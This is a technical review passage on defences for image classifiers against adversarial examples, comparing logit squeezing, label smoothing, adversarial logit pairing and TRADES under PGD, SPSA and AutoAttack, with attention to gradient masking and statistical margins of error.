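The numerator is the lead of the right class, and the denominator measures how quickly an attacker can reduce it. Halving all the logits halves both, so the ratio stays the same, as argued above. They found that adversarial training shrinks the lead but shrinks the denominator much more. In their MNIST networks, logit squeezing with noise also shrank the denominator, and it widened the lead. They concluded that logit squeezing with noise could imitate adversarial training without the added computation. However, the formula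 uses only the slope at the image, so it can overestimate the robustness of a network whose loss surface bends sharply a short distance away.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a large network, a strong squeezing penalty and noise with a standard deviation of 30 levels, nearly four times ε. Under 20 steps of PGD, this network had 52.3% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It also had higher accuracy on clean images, 90.5% compared with 87.3%, and took about a quarter as much computation to train.

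They tested for gradient masking. With nine random restarts, accuracy fell only to 49.9%. They also ran PGD on a different loss, the gap between the highest incorrect logit and the correct one, which reduced accuracy to 49.7% after 20 steps and 40.9% after 1,000. They conceded that their network was less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks. An attack with no effective limit on ε reduced accuracy to 0%, and plots of the loss around eight images looked smooth.

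These checks are more extensive than those of Kannan and colleagues, but they leave much untested. When $q$ = 0.001, nine starts would find an adversarial example less than 1% of the time, so the small effect of restarts is weak evidence about images where good starting points are rare. Shafahi and colleagues report no attack that combined many steps with many restarts, and no attack that used random search. Their CIFAR-100 results show the same sensitivity to the number of steps. When the attack was lengthened from 7 to 200 steps, a squeezed network's accuracy dropped from 37.1% to 26.0%, while that of a network trained against a weak two-step attack dropped from 20.1% to 16.5%.

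The 40.9% is therefore an upper bound that a better attack might lower considerably. It is compatible with the 1.7% that Mosbach and colleagues found for LSQ on CIFAR-10, because they allowed changes twice as large and trained a smaller network with different settings. Still, given this difference, their result cannot be assumed to hold for every network trained with logit squeezing.

### Label smoothing and a new logit penalty

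Results on label smoothing, a method closely related to logit squeezing, make a large further drop more likely. Label smoothing trains a network toward targets that are less than fully certain, which also keeps the logits small. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used an extreme version on CIFAR-10, with a target of 0.19 for the right class and 0.09 for each of the other nine. This narrowed the range of the logits from about [−5, 15] to about [−0.1, 0.7]. They attacked this network and an adversarially trained one at ε = 8.

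| Attack | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 86.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.8% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 18 restarts with varying target classes | 25.0% | 50.3% |
| Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| PGD, 20 restarts from chosen starting points | 0.15% | 49.1% |
| PGD images made on an undefended network | 8.2% | 85.2% |

Auto-PGD is the version of PGD in AutoAttack that begins with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls. The attack with chosen starting points selects them to make the network's outputs differ widely between runs. Label smoothing looked far better than adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but it had almost no robustness. The network trained with label smoothing misclassified adversarial images made on a different network much more often than those made with its own gradients, which is hard to explain without gradient masking.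 *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* had reported in 2019 that label smoothing was weak against highly optimized white-box attacks.

Label smoothing differs from squeezing with heavy noise, and the network of Shafahi and colleagues behaved differently in that it kept at least 67% accuracy on images transferred from an adversarially trained network. But Fu and colleagues transferred their images from an undefended network, so the two tests are hard to compare.

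Logit penalties are still in use. In March 2026, Zhang, Lou and colleagues reported robustness on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, again at ε = 8, in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*. Their penalty acts on the variance of an image's logits. During training, they also replaced the pixels most closely tied to the loss gradient with noise and added a term that encourages consistent outputs. Their ResNet-18 scored 62.7% under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.1% for a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

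They also ran both versions of Auto-PGD from AutoAttack. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced their network's accuracy to 36.9%, almost 26 points lower than ordinary PGD did, while the TRADES network's accuracy was only 0.2 points lower. With the other loss, which rescaling the logits does not affect, their network scored 43.3% and TRADES 42.3%. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so accuracy is at most 36.9% for their network and 42.3% for TRADES.

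Zhang and colleagues describe these as stress tests and do not claim to have run the full AutoAttack suite. Their tests leave out Square Attack, which had cut the accuracy of CLP and LSQ to near zero on MNIST in a single run. Fu and colleagues also saw a large gap between PGD and Auto-PGD with label smoothing, so the 36.9% may well fall further.

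## Adversarial logit pairing combined with adversarial training

Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding ALP to adversarial training, but neither of Google's released networks combined the two. In October 2018, Mosbach and colleagues trained networks that did, using the same three datasets as for CLP and LSQ, and ran the same attacks on them.

Each network's name shows which images it learned to classify. A "Plain + ALP" network learned to classify only clean images and used adversarial examples only in the pairing penalty, as in Google's released networks. A "50% AT" network trained on batches of half clean and half adversarial images, as Kannan and colleagues did. A "100% AT" network trained only on adversarial examples, as in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. The "50% AT + ALP" and "100% AT + ALP" networks were also trained with the pairing penalty.

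### MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the table, "strongest PGD" is the tuned attack with 10,000 restarts on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | No attack | Default PGD | SPSA | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain + ALP | 98.5% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| MNIST | 50% AT | 99.1% | 95.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| MNIST | 50% AT + ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | 100% AT | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 88.0% |
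| MNIST | 100% AT + ALP | 98.4% | 96.6% | 95.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain + ALP | 71.5% | 23.6% | 16.3% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% AT | 73.8% | 18.6% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% AT + ALP | 70.4% | 21.8% | 14.9% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% AT | 65.7% | 16.0% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% AT + ALP | 65.7% | 19.0% | 11.7% | 6.4% |

The CIFAR-10 scores are low partly because ε = 16 is twice the usual limit for that dataset.

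Plain + ALP did surprisingly well, given that Google's networks collapsed after the same kind of training. In principle, pairing can be enough, because if an image and all its altered versions had identical logits, the network would put them in the same class and would only have to learn to classify the clean image.

The differences between the networks are small, and each score comes from only 1,000 test images. If a network's true accuracy under an attack is $p$, about 95% of random samples of $n$ images give a score within

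$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of it. For $p$ = 0.88 and $n$ = 1,000, that is 2.0 percentage points. The margin on a difference between two networks is wider, just under 3 points on MNIST, because both scores vary. Compared with 50% AT, Plain + ALP gained 0.7 points there and 50% AT + ALP gained 1.7, while adding ALP to 100% AT cost 2.3. Any of these could be chance. On CIFAR-10, Plain + ALP beat 50% AT by 3.4 points, with a margin of about 2.5, so that gain is probably not an accident of sampling.

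These margins assume a separate sample of images for each network. If all the networks were tested on the same 1,000 images, the comparison would probably be more precise, since some images are hard for every network. But Mosbach and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and a second network trained the same way might score differently.

The paper's text says that Plain + ALP improves on adversarial training alone by 1.7 points on MNIST, but its table shows a difference of 0.7 points. The 1.7 figure matches the gap between 50% AT + ALP and 50% AT, so it probably belongs to that comparison.

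### Tiny ImageNet and the attacker's target

On Tiny ImageNet, the networks' ranking depends on which wrong class the attacker targets. The table gives accuracy under the tuned attack with 100 restarts, for random and least likely target classes. The second column shows how Mosbach and colleagues made the adversarial examples for training.

| Training | Training examples | No attack | Random target | Least likely target |
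|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain + ALP | Least likely target | 53.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 50% AT | Least likely target | 46.3% | 9.4% | 13.3% |
| 50% AT + ALP | Least likely target | 45.2% | 13.5% | 17.4% |
| 100% AT | Least likely target | 41.2% | 16.3% | 21.8% |
| 100% AT + ALP | Least likely target | 37.0% | 16.5% | 19.7% |
| 50% AT | Untargeted | 54.7% | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| 50% AT + ALP | Untargeted | 37.4% | 20.1% | 22.2% |

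On this dataset, Plain + ALP scored 17.2% under default PGD with random targets and 0.8% under the strongest attack, about the same as an undefended network. (The appendix, which is the source of the 0.0%, gives 0.3% for what seems to be the same setup.) Leaving out the classification loss on adversarial examples therefore did no harm on the two easier datasets but left the network with almost no robustness on this one. Mosbach and colleagues do not explain the difference.

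With least likely targets in training, ALP raised the accuracy of 50% AT under the random-target attack from 9.4% to 13.5%, which is more than sampling error would explain. Under the same attack, it raised the accuracy of 100% AT from 16.3% to 16.5%, but it lowered that network's accuracy on clean images from 41.2% to 37.0%. When the attacker targeted the least likely class instead, ALP lowered the accuracy of 100% AT by 2.1 points. The untargeted 50% AT network ranked second of these seven under random targets and fifth under least likely ones.

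Based on the lower score in each row, ALP added 4.6 points to 50% AT with untargeted examples, 4.1 points to 50% AT with targeted examples, and 0.2 points to 100% AT. The 4.6-point gain was accompanied by a 17-point drop in accuracy on clean images. None of these gains is close to the 24 points that Kannan and colleagues reported on ImageNet.

### Real robustness or gradient masking

Mosbach and colleagues left open whether ALP's remaining advantage was real or came from a distorted loss surface. An advantage that shrinks under stronger attacks would suggest masking, but with 50% adversarial training it held steady. On CIFAR-10, ALP led by 3.2 points under default PGD, 3.5 under SPSA and 3.2 under the strongest attack. On MNIST, it led by 1.6 points under the default attack and 1.7 under the strongest.

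With 100% AT, however, ALP led by 3.0 points on CIFAR-10 under default PGD but trailed by 0.1 under SPSA and by 0.3 under the strongest attack. On MNIST, a lead of 1.4 points became a deficit of 2.3. Masking would produce this pattern, though the differences are again small enough that chance could account for much of it.

The plots of the loss surface are also inconclusive. Around the MNIST test images, the Plain + ALP network's loss had a local maximum at the clean image, which should hinder PGD, yet the network resisted PGD with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, its loss surface looked suitable for gradient-based attacks, and 100 restarts lowered its accuracy only from 11.7% to 10.7%.

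### How pairing shrinks the logits

Summers and Dinneen, in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), argued that much of ALP's benefit has little to do with pairing. Write the logits of an image and of its adversarial version as $\gamma u$ and $\gamma v$, where $\gamma$ is a common scale. The pairing penalty, with the factor of one half that they use, and its derivative are then

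$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2\|u-v\|_2^2, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial \gamma} = \gamma\,\|u-v\|_2^2$$

With a small learning rate $\eta$, one gradient descent step on the penalty alone changes $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\eta\|u-v\|_2^2)$, which is closer to zero whenever the two sets of logits differ. The cross-entropy loss prevents $\gamma$ from reaching zero, which would minimize the penalty but make the network give every class the same score.

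Expanding the square shows the same thing another way:

$$\|f(x)-f(\tilde{x})\|_2^2 = \|f(x)\|_2^2 - 2f(x)^{T}f(\tilde{x}) + \|f(\tilde{x})\|_2^2$$

The first and last terms are logit squeezing, applied to the clean image and the altered one. Only the middle term pairs the two images' logits. For the cat in the made-up batch, with logits of 6, 2 and 1 before the attack and 3, 5 and 1 after it, the sum is 41 − 58 + 35 = 18.

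They also argue that the penalty partly duplicates adversarial training. It raises the "cat" logit of the altered cat image, but the cross-entropy loss on that image already does so, usually more strongly. The penalty's new effect is to lower the clean image's "cat" logit and raise its "dog" logit, much as label smoothing does.

Summers and Dinneen tested adversarial logit pairing (ALP) combined with adversarial training on an 18-layer ResNet, using CIFAR-10 and an ε of just under 8. ALP reduced the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. They then kept adversarial training but replaced pairing with logit squeezing, trying a range of strengths. At the best strength, squeezing recovered slightly more than half of ALP's accuracy gain under a 10-step PGD attack. Adding squeezing to a network trained with ALP lowered accuracy at every strength, presumably because ALP was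 already squeezing the logits enough.

About half of ALP's gain seems to come from smaller logits. This casts some doubt on the gain, because CLP and LSQ did poorly under stronger attacks, although logit squeezing may behave differently when combined with adversarial training than it does alone.

They also ran longer attacks, but ALP's lead over adversarial training barely changed, from 48.5% against 45.3% under 20 steps of PGD to 48.3% against 45.2% under 1,000 steps. Under SPSA, on 1,000 images, the lead shrank to 46.1% against 45.4%. They concluded that ALP probably masks gradients in a way that does not show up even under 1,000 steps of PGD, but that it also gives a real gain. The claim of a real gain is hard to defend for ALP, because a lead of 0.7 points is well within the margin of error for 1,000 images. The evidence for masking is also weak, because the PGD scores appear to come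 from the full test set rather than the same 1,000 images.

### ALP under AutoAttack

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) still include ALP and CLP among the methods they compare. Both papers mainly study how often a network stays correct under random changes, which is a weaker requirement than resisting an attacker. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty related to ALP's. It limits the distance between clean and adversarial logits so that a network that learns to resist a new kind of attack stays robust to older ones.

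*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) provides more direct evidence about ALP. It tests ALP with AutoAttack and compares it with ordinary adversarial training at ε = 8, on an 18-layer ResNet and a larger Wide ResNet. For the 18-layer ResNet, the table reports results from the training checkpoint that did best under 20-step PGD.

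| Dataset and network | AT, PGD | ALP, PGD | AT, AutoAttack | ALP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.3% | 52.4% | 46.3% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 28.4% | 28.1% | 23.9% | 23.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 59.0% | 59.1% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 48.8% | 53.6% | 47.8% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 28.1% | 28.6% | 24.0% | 24.5% |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack eliminated ALP's 2.1-point lead with the smaller network and cut its lead with the larger one from 4.8 points to 1.9. On SVHN, ALP had no visible lead under PGD but led by 2.7 points under AutoAttack. With full test sets of 10,000 images or more, the margin of error on these differences is about 0.9 to 1.4 points. ALP therefore has a small but measurable advantage on SVHN and with the larger network on CIFAR-10, and none in the other three comparisons.

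Liu and colleagues replaced ALP's penalty because they considered it too demanding. Clean and adversarial images follow quite different distributions, they argue, so forcing their logits to be equal in absolute size costs accuracy on clean images. In their CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18, ALP had 79.7% accuracy on clean images and ordinary adversarial training had 84.3%. Their own penalty first divides each set of logits by its length:

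$$(1-p_{\text{clean}})\left\|\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|_2}-\frac{f(\tilde{x})}{\|f(\tilde{x})\|_2}\right\|_2^2$$

The weight on the penalty depends on $p_{\text{clean}}$, the probability the network assigns to the correct class on the clean image, and is larger when the network is unsure.

Dividing the logits by their length also prevents the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking them, a loophole that Summers and Dinneen described. In the made-up cat example, halving all the logits leaves the squared distance between the two normalized sets at 0.47 and raises the weight from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the whole penalty increases.

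The change raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images back to 84.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from ALP's 46.1% to 46.6%. Under 20-step PGD, it did slightly worse than ALP (51.6% against 52.4%), so a researcher who relied on PGD would have picked ALP. But ordinary adversarial training scored 46.3% under AutoAttack, so neither penalty clearly improved robustness on this dataset.

### Masking in TRADES

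TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, beat ALP under AutoAttack in all five of these comparisons. It also pairs clean and adversarial outputs, but it compares probabilities instead of logits:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the class probabilities for an image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The classification loss is computed only on the clean image. TRADES therefore has the same structure as Plain + ALP, and its results show that such a method can produce real robustness on CIFAR-10.

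Adversarial training does not reliably prevent gradient masking, however. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some TRADES networks score much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, and they traced the gap to gradient masking. Masking appears more often with a low β, small batches, a high learning rate or a larger number of classes. Two training runs that differ only in random seed can produce one network that masks its gradients and one that doesn't. If ALP behaves similarly, comparisons that train one network per method cannot show how much of its gain is real.

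A quick way to detect the problem is to compare accuracy under 10-step PGD with accuracy under Square Attack. A lower score under Square Attack is one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Li and colleagues also looked at how well the gradients at different steps of an attack agree in direction, and at a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

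$$\mathrm{FOSC}(\tilde{x}) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} (x'-\tilde{x})^{T}\,\nabla_{\tilde{x}} L(\theta, \tilde{x}, y)$$

FOSC estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss if the gradient at its final point $\tilde{x}$ stayed the same. Suppose a pixel started at 100, ε is 8, and its gradient is positive, so brightening it should raise the loss. The pixel contributes nothing to FOSC if the attack has brought it to 108, but contributes five times its gradient if the attack has left it at 103. On a smooth loss surface, PGD soon pushes most pixels to the end of their range, and FOSC falls close to zero. On a rugged surface, the gradient keeps changing sign, so the pixels move back and forth and FOSC stays high.

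The measure takes little enough computation to use during training, and Li and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to the training images when it rises too far. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature survey with an accompanying testing tool, uses FOSC to screen networks before running slower attacks. FOSC flagged 11 of 12 configurations known to mask their gradients, which is encouraging, but 12 is too few to establish how often the check would miss one.
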